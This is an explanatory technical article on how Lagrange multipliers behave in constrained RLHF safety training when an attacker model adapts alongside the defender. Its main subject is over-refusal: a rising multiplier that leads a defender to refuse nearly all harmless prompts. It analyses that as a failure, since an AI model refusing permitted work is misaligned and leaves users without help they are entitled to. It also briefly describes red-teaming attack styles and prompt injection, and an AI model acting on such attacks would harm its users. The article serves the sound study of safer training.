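# Lagrange multipliers in language model safety training against an adapting attacker

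## What is constrained RLHF, and what does the multiplier do?

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a set limit. Training enforces the limit with a number called the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. The training procedure raises the multiplier when the average harm score is above the limit and lowers it when the score is below.

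Constrained RLHF was designed for prompts that people collect in advance. Some safety training now uses prompts from a second model trained to provoke failures. As the attacks improve, average harm can rise, which raises the multiplier, possibly until the model refuses nearly everything. Few experiments have combined constrained RLHF with this kind of attacker, so much of what follows draws on separate studies of each.

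### From human rankings to two scores

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes ordinary RLHF in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first phase. The literature calls the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x.

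The reward model turns a prompt and a response into one number, r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to human choices:

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores are each predicted to be chosen half the time, while an answer that leads by 2 points is predicted to be chosen about 88 percent of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them. A score learned from rankings alone therefore has no natural zero and no obvious place to set a limit.

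A single ranking also forces annotators to trade helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised reply is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so no single "better" label captures both. In the study, annotators ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when the questions were separate, at 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent when they gave one overall preference.

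The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, whose output c(x, y) is the harm cost. Its training loss has two parts. The ranking part works as above, except that the more harmful answer should get the higher number. The label part pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the label part as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. On that reading, an answer with a cost of 2 has about an 88 percent chance of counting as more harmful than the boundary answer, and one with a cost of −3 has about a 5 percent chance.

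Zero now means the same thing for every prompt, so a limit on harm is meaningful, but the score is still an estimate. The cost model from the first round of training put 95.62 percent of test answers on the correct side of zero, and the cost models from the next two rounds put about 85 percent there. All three ranked only about three quarters of pairs correctly.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

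Write J for the mean cost, the average of c(x, y) over the prompts used in training and the responses the model currently gives to them. Write b for the cost threshold, the highest mean cost that the developers will accept. Constrained RLHF then solves this problem:

maximise the mean of r(x, y), subject to J ≤ b

Later work usually includes the drift penalty in the quantity being maximised, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does. Otherwise the formulation has changed little, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard objective.

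Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a score, and a side condition is not a score. The Lagrangian method folds the condition into one:

L = mean reward − λ(J − b), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the multiplier. Training maximizes L over policies while minimizing it over λ, and the minimization enforces the constraint. If a policy violates the constraint, J − b is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, J − b is negative and L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only the mean reward.

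For any given λ, the term λb is constant, so the language model trains on an adjusted score for each response, r − λc. Suppose, as an invented example, that a direct answer has reward 4 and cost 2, while a refusal has reward 0 and cost −3. At λ = 0.5 the answer scores 3 and the refusal 1.5, but at λ = 1 the answer scores 2 and the refusal 3. The refusal scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8.

The violation, g, is the difference J − b. Dai and colleagues use a different notation. They add a constant d to the mean cost and require the sum to be at most zero, so their threshold is −d and what they call the expected cost objective is the violation.

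| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | mean cost | average harm cost over current prompts and responses | expected cost objective minus d |
| b | cost threshold | highest mean cost the constraint allows | −d |
| g = J − b | violation | positive when mean cost exceeds the threshold; −g is the slack | expected cost objective |
| λ | multiplier | non-negative weight on harm cost | λ |
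| α | multiplier step size | how strongly one measured violation changes λ | α |

### A price on harm

A one-variable problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows why economists read a Lagrange multiplier as a price. Suppose we want the smallest value of x², but x must be at least 1. The answer is x = 1. We can replace the requirement with a price of λ for each unit by which x falls short of 1, which means minimising x² + λ(1 − x). The minimum is at x = λ/2. Setting λ = 1 gives x = 0.5, which is too low, and λ = 3 gives x = 1.5, which is higher than required. Setting λ = 2 gives x = 1, the same answer as the original problem.

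That 2 is also the rate at which the best value of x² changes as we move the limit. If we relax the requirement from 1 to 0.9, the best value falls from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is about twice the 0.1 change in the limit. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* give the example of a firm with a fixed stock of raw material, where the multiplier is the most the firm would pay for one more unit. In constrained RLHF the limited resource is permitted harm, so an optimal λ of 2 means that raising the threshold b by 0.1 would increase mean reward by roughly 0.2 points.

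If the requirement in the small problem were x ≥ −1, the unconstrained answer x = 0 would satisfy it and the optimal multiplier would be zero. Likewise, in training, λ is zero at the optimum whenever mean cost is strictly below the threshold. In general, λ × g = 0 at the optimum, so λ can be positive there only when the constraint holds with equality. An optimal λ well above zero therefore indicates that helpfulness and the harm limit conflict on these prompts and at this threshold.

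Adding a weighted penalty to the objective does not always give the same result as imposing a constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value in constrained reinforcement learning under Slater's condition, also called strict feasibility, which requires that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare. The proof does not guarantee that a particular training run will reach that value, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

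Adjusting the multiplier during training worked better than fixing it at the start when Dai and colleagues compared the two on the same 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal λ should do just as well, so the comparison mainly supports the claim that a good value is hard to guess in advance. The evidence comes from one base model and one family of prompts.

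### Whose prompts does the average cover?

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues first required c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. They replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter constraint. A language model gives some probability to an enormous number of responses, and training samples only a few of them. A batch of samples can estimate an average, however, and the average has the same form as the mean reward that the algorithm already maximises.

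Because the relaxed constraint applies only to the mean cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts. One response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5, so the mean of −2.5 satisfies a threshold of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They also started with a model whose mean cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

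A second consequence, less discussed but more important here, is that J depends on the mix of training prompts because it is an average over them. For example, if a model's responses have an average cost of −4 on ordinary prompts and +3 on skilled attacks, J is −2.6 when attacks make up 20 percent of the training prompts and +0.2 when they make up 60 percent. With b at zero, the same model easily satisfies the constraint on the first mixture and violates it on the second. A change in harm costs that comes from new prompts, with the model unchanged, is a cost shift.

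Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this. Du and colleagues note that the ideal solution to its final phase does not depend on the distribution of prompts at all, because the best response to each prompt can be worked out separately. Their formulas imply something similar for the constrained problem once λ is fixed: the ideal policy starts from the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with r − λc, prompt by prompt. The mix of prompts enters only through the value of λ. But λ is a single number that applies everywhere. If harder attacks push it up, the model's answers to harmless questions shift towards lower harm cost as well. (A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so the separation is never this clean.)

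In *Safe RLHF*, the prompts changed only between rounds of training, when researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that worked. In attacker–defender training, the prompts change continuously as one model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that draw out failures and another, the defender, learns to answer them well. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces the approach from early work that trained an attacker against a fixed defender to later designs that update both. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a single model play both roles in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They score harm and refusal with fixed rewards and do not use a constraint with a multiplier. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI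 trained an attacker alongside a varied set of defenders and used it in training GPT-5.6, mainly to defend against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads.

When such a game includes a constraint, J becomes the average harm cost of the defender's responses to the attacker's current prompts, and the attacker is rewarded for increasing it. The violation g can turn positive because the defender has become less safe, or because the attacker has found more effective prompts while the defender has not changed. The multiplier responds only to g, so it reacts the same way in both cases.

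## How is the multiplier updated during training?

A good value of λ is hard to guess in advance, so constrained RLHF searches for one during training by alternating small updates to the language model with small updates to λ. The formula for updating λ has two main versions, and one can change λ about ten times as fast as the other in response to the same violation.

### One training step

An appendix to *Safe RLHF* by Dai and colleagues sets out the procedure. One step runs as follows:

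1. The current model answers a batch of prompts. In the published runs each processor handled 16 prompts at a time, with two responses to each.
2. The reward model and the cost model each score every complete response.
3. The new costs enter a moving average, which serves as the estimate of mean cost J. Subtracting the threshold b gives the violation g.
4. The update rule changes λ according to g.
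5. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to raise reward minus λ times cost. PPO limits how far a single update can move the model.

Steps 4 and 5 can run in either order. Dai and colleagues' formulas compute both updates from the same model and the same λ, so they don't specify an order. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates λ first and then uses the new value in the policy update. The order hardly matters if λ changes slowly, as the theory requires. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classic proof that λ converges to its optimal value assumes the policy learns on a faster timescale than λ. This means the model should have nearly finished adapting to the current λ before λ changes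 much.

Step 3 uses a moving average because a single batch gives a noisy estimate. If costs vary between responses with a standard deviation of 4, the mean of 16 responses is typically off by about 1 point, enough to flip the sign of a small violation. With 128 responses, the typical error falls to about 0.35. A run script by PKU-Alignment, the team behind the Safe RLHF code, sets the window at 128 costs.

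Averaging also causes delay. With 16 new costs per step, a window of 128 covers eight steps. Suppose harder prompts suddenly lift the true mean cost from 3 points below the threshold to 3 points above it. The average reaches the threshold after four steps and reflects the full violation only after eight. The same delay occurs when costs fall, so λ can keep rising for several steps after the true mean cost has dropped back below the threshold.

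### The additive rule

The standard way to change λ is to add a multiple of the violation and stop at zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + αg)

The update rule follows from the Lagrangian, L = mean reward − λg. Training minimises L over λ, and each unit added to λ lowers L by g, so a downhill step adds αg to λ. A negative λ would reward harm, so the rule takes the maximum of the result and zero. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the rule in this form.

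OmniSafe updates λ with whichever optimiser the user chooses, and only plain gradient descent matches the formula exactly. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each step by the size of recent violations, so a steady violation of 0.3 can move λ about as fast as a steady violation of 3.

As long as λ stays above zero, the additive rule makes it equal to its starting value plus α times the sum of all violations so far. Spoor and colleagues trace the method's tendency to oscillate to this accumulation. Take four successive violations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with α at 0.04. The multiplier rises by 0.12, then 0.08, then 0.04, and then stops. It is at its highest just when mean cost gets back to the threshold. Training then applies its heaviest penalty so far to a model that already meets the limit, and mean cost tends to go on falling. The violation turns negative, λ starts to come down, and the cycle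 can begin again from the other side. OmniSafe's documentation lists overshoot among the known problems of Lagrangian methods. (PID control, a refinement from engineering, adds terms for the current violation and its recent trend.)

### The logarithmic rule

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλg

Taking exponentials of both sides gives λ ← λ × e^(αλg). The exponent contains λ because this rule applies the same gradient method to ln λ. A small increase in ln λ raises λ in proportion to its current size, so the slope of λg with respect to ln λ is λg, rather than g as in the additive rule. This update keeps λ positive without taking a maximum with 0.

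However, the logarithmic rule's response speed depends heavily on the current value of λ. For small steps, the logarithmic rule changes λ by about αλ²g, while the additive rule changes it by αg. The two changes are equal at λ = 1. The logarithmic rule moves λ about 25 times as far as the additive rule at λ = 5, but only about a hundredth as far at λ = 0.1.

Looking at 1/λ makes the pattern simpler. The rule multiplies 1/λ by e^(−αλg), which is close to 1 − αλg when αλg is small. So:

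new 1/λ ≈ (1/λ)(1 − αλg) = 1/λ − αg

Under a constant violation, then, 1/λ falls by about αg at every update. In the smooth approximation, if λ starts at λ₀, 1/λ reaches zero after about 1/(αgλ₀) updates, and λ grows without bound as it does so. The actual rule moves in separate steps, so λ stays finite at each one, but it still grows far faster than exponentially.

Some numbers show how abrupt this is. They come from the formula, not from a training run. Let α be 0.04, the step size in the second and third rounds of *Safe RLHF*, and hold the violation at 3, so that αg is 0.12. Starting from 1, λ takes these values:

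1.13, 1.29, 1.51, 1.81, 2.24, 2.94, 4.18, 6.89, 15.8, 104

It needs seven updates to get past 4 and passes 5 on the eighth. The eleventh update would take it above 20 million.

When λ starts at 0.1, the same violation has little effect at first. λ takes about 75 updates to reach 1, because 1/λ has to fall from 10 to 1 at 0.12 per update (the exact formula gives 77 updates). The table, also calculated, compares the two rules with α = 0.04 throughout.

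| Situation | Additive rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| λ starts at 1, g = 3: updates to pass 5 | 34 | 8 |
| λ starts at 0.1, g = 3: updates to pass 1 | 8 | 77 |
| λ starts at 1, g = −3: value after 100 updates | 0 | about 0.08 |
| g then changes to 3: further updates to pass 1 | 9 | 103 |

The last two rows describe a period in which costs stay below the limit, followed by a violation. Under the additive rule, λ reaches zero on the ninth update of this period and stays there, so a thousand such updates have the same effect as ten. Under the logarithmic rule, 1/λ keeps growing for as long as there is slack. If the violation is as large as the slack was, λ then takes about as many updates to return to its old value as the period of slack lasted. Under this rule, λ therefore reacts slowly to rising costs after a long period of safe behaviour.

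When λ is very high, αλg is no longer small and the approximation fails. Suppose λ has climbed to 104 and the violation of 3 turns into a slack of 3. A single update multiplies λ by e^(−12.5), reducing it to about 0.0004. Returning it to 1 would take more than 20,000 updates at a violation of 3. The PKU-Alignment script prevents this by capping λ at 5.

The calculation makes the extreme assumption that the violation stays at 3 while λ multiplies. In ordinary training, the rising penalty leads the model to reduce its harm costs, so g shrinks before λ grows very large. The calculation applies when these costs stay high because the model cannot reduce them quickly enough or something else keeps raising them.

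The choice of rule also affects how much the starting value matters. OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large initial λ or a large step size can leave the trained agent with low reward, and that small ones can leave it violating the constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text, found much less sensitivity to the initial λ. It used the additive rule with an upper limit on λ. When the initial λ was varied on one 7-billion-parameter model, win rates for helpfulness and safety both ended at about 70 percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

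Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks, since OmniSafe's algorithms mostly control simulated robots. But the result of Ji and colleagues also may not carry over to the logarithmic rule, which corrects a low starting value much more slowly. With αg at 0.12, the additive rule takes nine updates to correct a starting value that is too low by 1, while the logarithmic rule takes more than 800 to rise from 0.01 to 1.

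### Dividing by 1 + λ

Step 5 trains the model on the score r − λc, and the differences between responses' scores grow with λ. In the earlier example of a direct answer (reward 4, cost 2) and a refusal (reward 0, cost −3), the refusal scores 1 point higher at λ = 1 and 91 points higher at λ = 19. Policy updates scale with these differences, so a rising multiplier would enlarge the updates and could destabilise training.

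Dai and colleagues prevent this by dividing the combined loss by 1 + λ. In the example, the refusal's lead becomes 0.5 at λ = 1 and 4.55 at λ = 19. The refusal still scores higher in both cases, since dividing by a positive number cannot change a ranking. OmniSafe also divides by 1 + λ, as does the Safe Policy Optimization library in its *Lagrangian Methods*.

After the division, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The two weights always add up to 1, so we can read them as shares of the update:

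| λ | Share for reward | Share for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 19 | 5% | 95% |

These are nominal shares. If reward scores vary much more between responses than costs do, reward will have more influence on the model than its share suggests.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight on cost below 1, so once λ is high, raising it further mainly reduces the weight on reward. Without the division, each increase in λ would make the penalty on harm heavier. Going from λ = 19 to λ = 99 raises the cost share only from 95 to 99 percent, but it cuts the reward share from 5 percent to 1. The same shares apply to every prompt, so at λ = 99 even the helpfulness of an answer about a recipe has almost no effect on training.

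Dai and colleagues split the penalty for drifting away from the starting model in half, subtracting one half from the reward and adding the other to the cost. When training combines the reward r and cost c as r − λc, the halves add up to (1 + λ)/2 times the full penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ then leaves half the penalty, whatever the value of λ. With their drift coefficient of 0.1, the effective coefficient is always 0.05.

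One more term is not divided at all. It trains the model on ordinary examples of good answers from the Alpaca dataset alongside reinforcement learning, to preserve what the model learned in the first phase. *Safe RLHF* gave this term a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Neither this term nor the drift penalty weakens as λ rises, so at high λ the model still has some protection against forgetting how to answer, even though the reward model has almost no influence.

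### The three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times in 2023. They began with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and started each later round from the previous round's model. In every round they collected new human rankings, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran the reinforcement learning steps described above. They changed the threshold after the first round.

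| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | mainly public safety datasets | the same, plus attacks written by researchers | the same, plus further attacks |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At a constant violation of 3, the logarithmic rule takes 28 updates to raise λ from 1 to above 5 with the first round's step size α, but only eight with the third round's.

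Some of the attacks that succeeded in this manual testing, known as red-teaming, asked the model to play a role. Others told it to list the advantages of something harmful or to write its answer as a computer program. These prompts made up a limited part of the training set, which also included questions unrelated to safety and safety questions that the model already handled well.

By the end, crowdworkers labelled 2.45 percent of responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.08 percent. The final model's helpfulness rating was also 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B's when human judges compared responses in pairs, and 245 points above when GPT-4 judged them, so the model had not become safe simply by refusing. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the multiplier, because the prompts, the cost model, the threshold and α all changed between rounds.

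For the first round, Dai and colleagues plot λ next to the moving average of cost. The curve shows that λ falls once the model meets the constraint, and they argue that this keeps training from pursuing harmlessness further than necessary. The formula predicts this behaviour, but the plot covers only one run, at the smallest of the step sizes.

Ji and colleagues describe their own curve in more detail. At the start, the model exceeded the threshold, and λ rose quickly to its upper limit and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. Then λ, reward and cost all oscillated, with cost staying near the threshold. Finally, reward and cost settled and λ declined to zero, as expected when cost is below the threshold. The oscillation matches Spoor and colleagues' account of the additive rule, although the two cases are not identical because λ has an upper limit here.

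Because the prompts in *Safe RLHF* stayed fixed within each round, a falling λ meant that the model had become safer by the cost model's estimate, apart from sampling noise. *Safe RLHF* retrained the cost model and reset λ to 0.5 or 1 for each new set of attacks. Without the reset, if λ had fallen to 0.08 during a long period in which the constraint was met, the logarithmic rule would have needed about 100 updates at a violation of 3 to bring it back to 1. An attacker that trains continuously alongside the defender leaves no break in which to reset λ.

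## How can a stronger attack end in blanket refusal?

When an attacker trains alongside the defender, a multiplier can push the defender into refusing nearly everything even though the defender never became less safe. The sequence has five steps:

1. The attacker learns to write more effective prompts.
2. Mean cost J jumps above the threshold b, because the same defender now gives more harmful responses.
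3. The positive violation raises λ.
4. Harm cost outweighs reward in the defender's updates.
5. The defender learns to refuse, which lowers harm cost without any need to recognise the attack.

Researchers have measured most of these steps separately, usually with fixed prompts or without a multiplier. The sequence as a whole is an inference.

### One violation, two causes

Write J(D, P) for the mean cost of defender D on prompts P. Between two points in training, the defender changes from D₀ to D₁ and the prompts change from P₀ to P₁. The change in mean cost then splits into two parts:

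J(D₁, P₁) − J(D₀, P₀) = [J(D₁, P₀) − J(D₀, P₀)] + [J(D₁, P₁) − J(D₁, P₀)]

The first bracket compares the two defenders on the old prompts, so it measures what the defender's own training did. The second holds the new defender fixed and changes the prompts, so it measures the cost shift. Here is an invented example with b at zero:

| Mean cost | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old defender | −1.0 | 2.0 |
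| New defender | −1.5 | 1.0 |

Mean cost rises by 2 points. The change in the defender contributes −0.5 and the change in the prompts contributes +2.5. (Counting the prompt change first gives −1.0 for the defender and +3.0 for the prompts, so the split depends on the order.) The defender has become safer on both sets of prompts, yet the violation goes from −1 to +1. λ rises just as it would if the prompts had stayed the same and the defender had become 2 points worse.

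Ordinary training produces only the top-left and bottom-right numbers in this table. To get the others, developers have to save old prompts or old models and run them against the current ones. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) did this with a separately trained attacker and defender, testing versions from different stages of training against each other, starting from 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early, the defender adapted quickly, and then the contest levelled off. This confirms that the first step happens in real training. But the comparison measured the defender's success at resisting attacks instead of a harm cost, and the defender trained on fixed rewards without a multiplier.

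The third step has more direct evidence. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The training limited both harmful assistance and refusals of harmless requests, and each limit had its own multiplier, capped at 10. In one test, Han raised the scorer's probabilities to the power 0.3 before using them in the penalties and the violations. This turns a probability of 0.10 into 0.50 but keeps the responses in the same order. Both multipliers climbed to 10 in all three runs. An independent judge found harmful replies to 7.1 percent of test attacks, compared with 7.5 percent when training used the original scores, so the multipliers did not climb because the model had become more dangerous.

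The same thing happened without deliberate distortion when one scorer in Han's study overstated refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points. The refusal multiplier rose to 2.8, although the judge counted only 2 percent of the replies as refusals.

Han's prompts were fixed, so the misleading violations came from the scorer. An attacker that raised the measured costs by the same amount would have the same immediate effect on λ, and it might not need to cause more harm to do so. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* reacts too strongly to trigger words and too little to meaning. If so, an attacker could raise J partly through its choice of words.

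### From a higher multiplier to more refusals

How much a higher λ changes the defender depends on the training algorithm. In *Safe RLHF*, which uses PPO, a higher λ shifts weight from reward to cost. Several attacker–defender studies instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

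That division can cancel the multiplier. In Han's setup, a response to a harmful prompt scored 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p was the estimated probability that it gave harmful help. The factor 1 + λ multiplies every difference between scores in the group equally, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Han found that λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while harm on test attacks stayed at 10.2 percent, no better than the 8.9 percent without any limit. λ affected training again when Han dropped the division or applied it to reward and cost separately.

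The cancellation was complete because reward and cost measured the same thing on harmful prompts. In constrained RLHF, a separate reward model scores helpfulness. Dividing r − λc by its standard deviation then normalizes the size of the update but doesn't change the relative weights of reward and cost, so at high λ, cost should still almost entirely determine how the responses in a group are ranked. Han did not test this prediction, which follows from the formula.

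As λ rises, refusal becomes the better choice on some prompts before others. The break-even value of λ for a prompt is the reward lost by refusing divided by the reduction in cost. In the earlier example, refusing lost 4 points of reward and lowered cost by 5, so the break-even was 0.8. If a harmless question has an answer with the same reward but a cost of −2, a refusal, at −3, lowers cost by only 1 point, and the break-even is 4. If the answer already has a cost of −3, refusing doesn't lower cost at all, and no value of λ makes refusal the better choice.

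An ideal defender would therefore keep answering some questions however high λ went. A real network is less precise, because training it to refuse one prompt also changes its replies to similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how strongly a training step on one type of prompt affects replies to another. It traced false refusals to a similarity, learned in pretraining, between toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic.

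Wen and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they removed the attacker and trained a defender on plainly worded harmful requests. The defender's compliance with harmless prompts written to look like attacks fell from 99.2 percent to 49.6 percent, but it still complied with 99.6 percent of a standard set of plainly worded harmless prompts. So training can make a model refuse harmless prompts because of how they look, even without a multiplier or a trained attacker.

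*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found a similar spread of refusal in a system that does have multipliers. The study trained steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and limited how often the model could refuse harmless prompts. At first, as the model refused more harmful prompts, it also refused more harmless ones. Over the first 150 steps, the multiplier on false refusals rose and corrected this. A system with a multiplier only on harm lacks this correction.

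The safety guarantees for attacker–defender games do not rule out blanket refusal either. Wen and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the defender's responses are safe for every prompt, assuming a refusal or other safe fallback is always available. A defender that refused everything would also meet that standard, so the incentive to answer has to come from the rewards for helpfulness.

### An example with indistinguishable prompts

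A defender faces a set of prompts that it cannot tell apart. A share a = 0.3 of them are harmful and the rest are harmless. Answering a harmless prompt earns a reward of 1, answering a harmful one causes harm h, and refusing any prompt gives zero reward and zero harm. The threshold b is 0.15.

Since the prompts look the same, the defender can only choose how often to answer. An answer earns 0.7 on average and costs 0.3h on average, so its adjusted score is 0.7 − 0.3λh. We can model the choice with a smooth curve:

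answer rate = σ((0.7 − 0.3λh)/0.2)

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the general form of this formula for an ideal policy with a drift penalty. The version here assumes the starting model answers half the time. The 0.2 is the strength of the drift penalty, called the temperature. A smaller temperature makes the choice between answering and refusing more abrupt.

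When h = 1, the mean cost is 0.3 times the answer rate, so the defender can answer at most half the prompts. At λ = 2.33, answering and refusing have equal scores and the answer rate is one half, so the constraint holds with equality.

Now the attacker finds harmful prompts that elicit responses with three times the cost, so h = 3. Before the defender adapts, it still answers half the prompts. The mean cost is 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the violation is 0.30, so either update rule raises λ.

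At h = 3, the constraint allows the defender to answer one prompt in six, and the formula gives that rate at a much lower multiplier, λ ≈ 1.14. If λ stays at 2.33 and the defender adapts to the new costs, the answer rate falls to about 0.1 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other values of h.

| Cost of a harmful answer, h | λ that the constraint needs | Answer rate at that λ | Answer rate if λ stays at 2.33 |
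|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 97% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 17% | 0.1% |

Much of the loss comes from the limit itself. At h = 3, even the best possible multiplier leaves only 17 percent of harmless prompts answered, because the defender cannot separate the others from the harmful ones. The multiplier causes the rest of the fall, from 17 percent to 0.1 percent.

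A higher share of harmful prompts has a similar effect. If h stays at 1 and a rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the needed λ falls to 1.34, with 30 percent of prompts answered. If λ stays at 2.33, the answer rate falls to about 3 percent.

### Counting the same shift twice

The defender responds to the penalty on a harmful answer, which is λ times h. If h triples to 3 while λ stays fixed, the penalty also triples, from 2.33 to 7. The constraint at h = 3 requires a penalty of only about 3.4, so λ should come down.

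The measured violation instead raises λ, which counts the cost shift twice, once in the costs themselves and again in the weight on them. Suppose the defender takes ten updates to react and α is 0.5, the step size Han used. With a violation of 0.30, λ rises by 0.15 per update and reaches 3.83. The penalty is then 11.5, and a defender that fully adapted to it would answer about one prompt in a million.

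The update rule goes wrong here because it uses the cost of a defender that is still answering half the prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that the correct direction for λ depends on the mean cost of a policy that has fully adapted to the current λ. In the example, that policy has a mean cost of about 0.0008 on the new prompts, far below the threshold, so λ should decrease.

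When the prompts are fixed and λ changes slowly, the current defender stays close to the fully adapted one, so the two measurements agree. The same work proves that, for fixed prompts, the adapted policy's mean cost never rises as λ rises. A positive violation then reliably means that λ is too low. The two measurements stop agreeing whenever an attacker changes the prompts faster than the defender can adapt.

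How much λ overshoots therefore depends on how quickly the defender adapts. If it adapts within one or two updates, λ hardly moves, and the violation soon turns into slack. But even then the answer rate falls to 0.1 percent at first, because that figure is calculated without any rise in λ. No attacker–defender experiment has tested the double-counting argument, which is based on the formula for the adjusted score.

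### When the multiplier does need to rise

Some stronger attacks do require a higher λ. The simplest case is a constraint that was slack before the attack. In the example, the defender can answer 97 percent of prompts with λ at zero when h = 0.5. If h then rises to 1, the required λ goes from 0 to 2.33, and the update rule correctly raises it.

In another case, the defender can recognise harmful prompts, so it can refuse them and still answer everything else. If complying earns a reward of r and incurs a cost of h, and refusing again scores zero, the break-even multiplier is r/h. An attack that only raises h lowers the break-even, so the existing λ is more than sufficient. The break-even rises if compliance becomes more rewarding. For example, moving from r = 1 and h = 2 to r = 3 and h = 3 doubles it from 0.5 to 1. An attacker might raise r by burying a harmful request in a long, legitimate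 task whose completion a reward model scores highly.

Disguised attacks can cause the opposite error in the multiplier. If an attack halves the cost that the cost model assigns to a harmful response, the break-even r/h doubles, but λ falls because the measured mean cost falls.

The same λ applies to recognisable attacks and to prompts that the defender finds ambiguous, so raising it for the attacks also lowers the answer rate on the ambiguous prompts. If λ has to rise to 3, that rate drops from 50 to 27 percent, even if h stays at 1.

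Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 strengthens the drift penalty, so the defender reacts less sharply to costs. If h then triples, an unchanged λ of 2.33 leaves the answer rate at 20 percent, slightly above the permitted 17 percent, and λ must rise to 2.57. For this shift, the needed λ falls only if the temperature is below about 0.87. The double-counting problem is therefore most serious when the drift penalty is weak compared with the rewards and costs.

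### Why recovery can be slow

Once the defender has stopped answering, J is below b, and λ starts to fall. In the example, costs cannot go below zero, so the slack can never exceed 0.15, half the size of the violation that pushed λ up. At α = 0.5, the additive rule needs at least 16 updates to bring λ down from 2.33 to 1.14, and at least 36 from 3.83. (A cost model that gives refusals strongly negative scores would allow more slack and a faster fall.)

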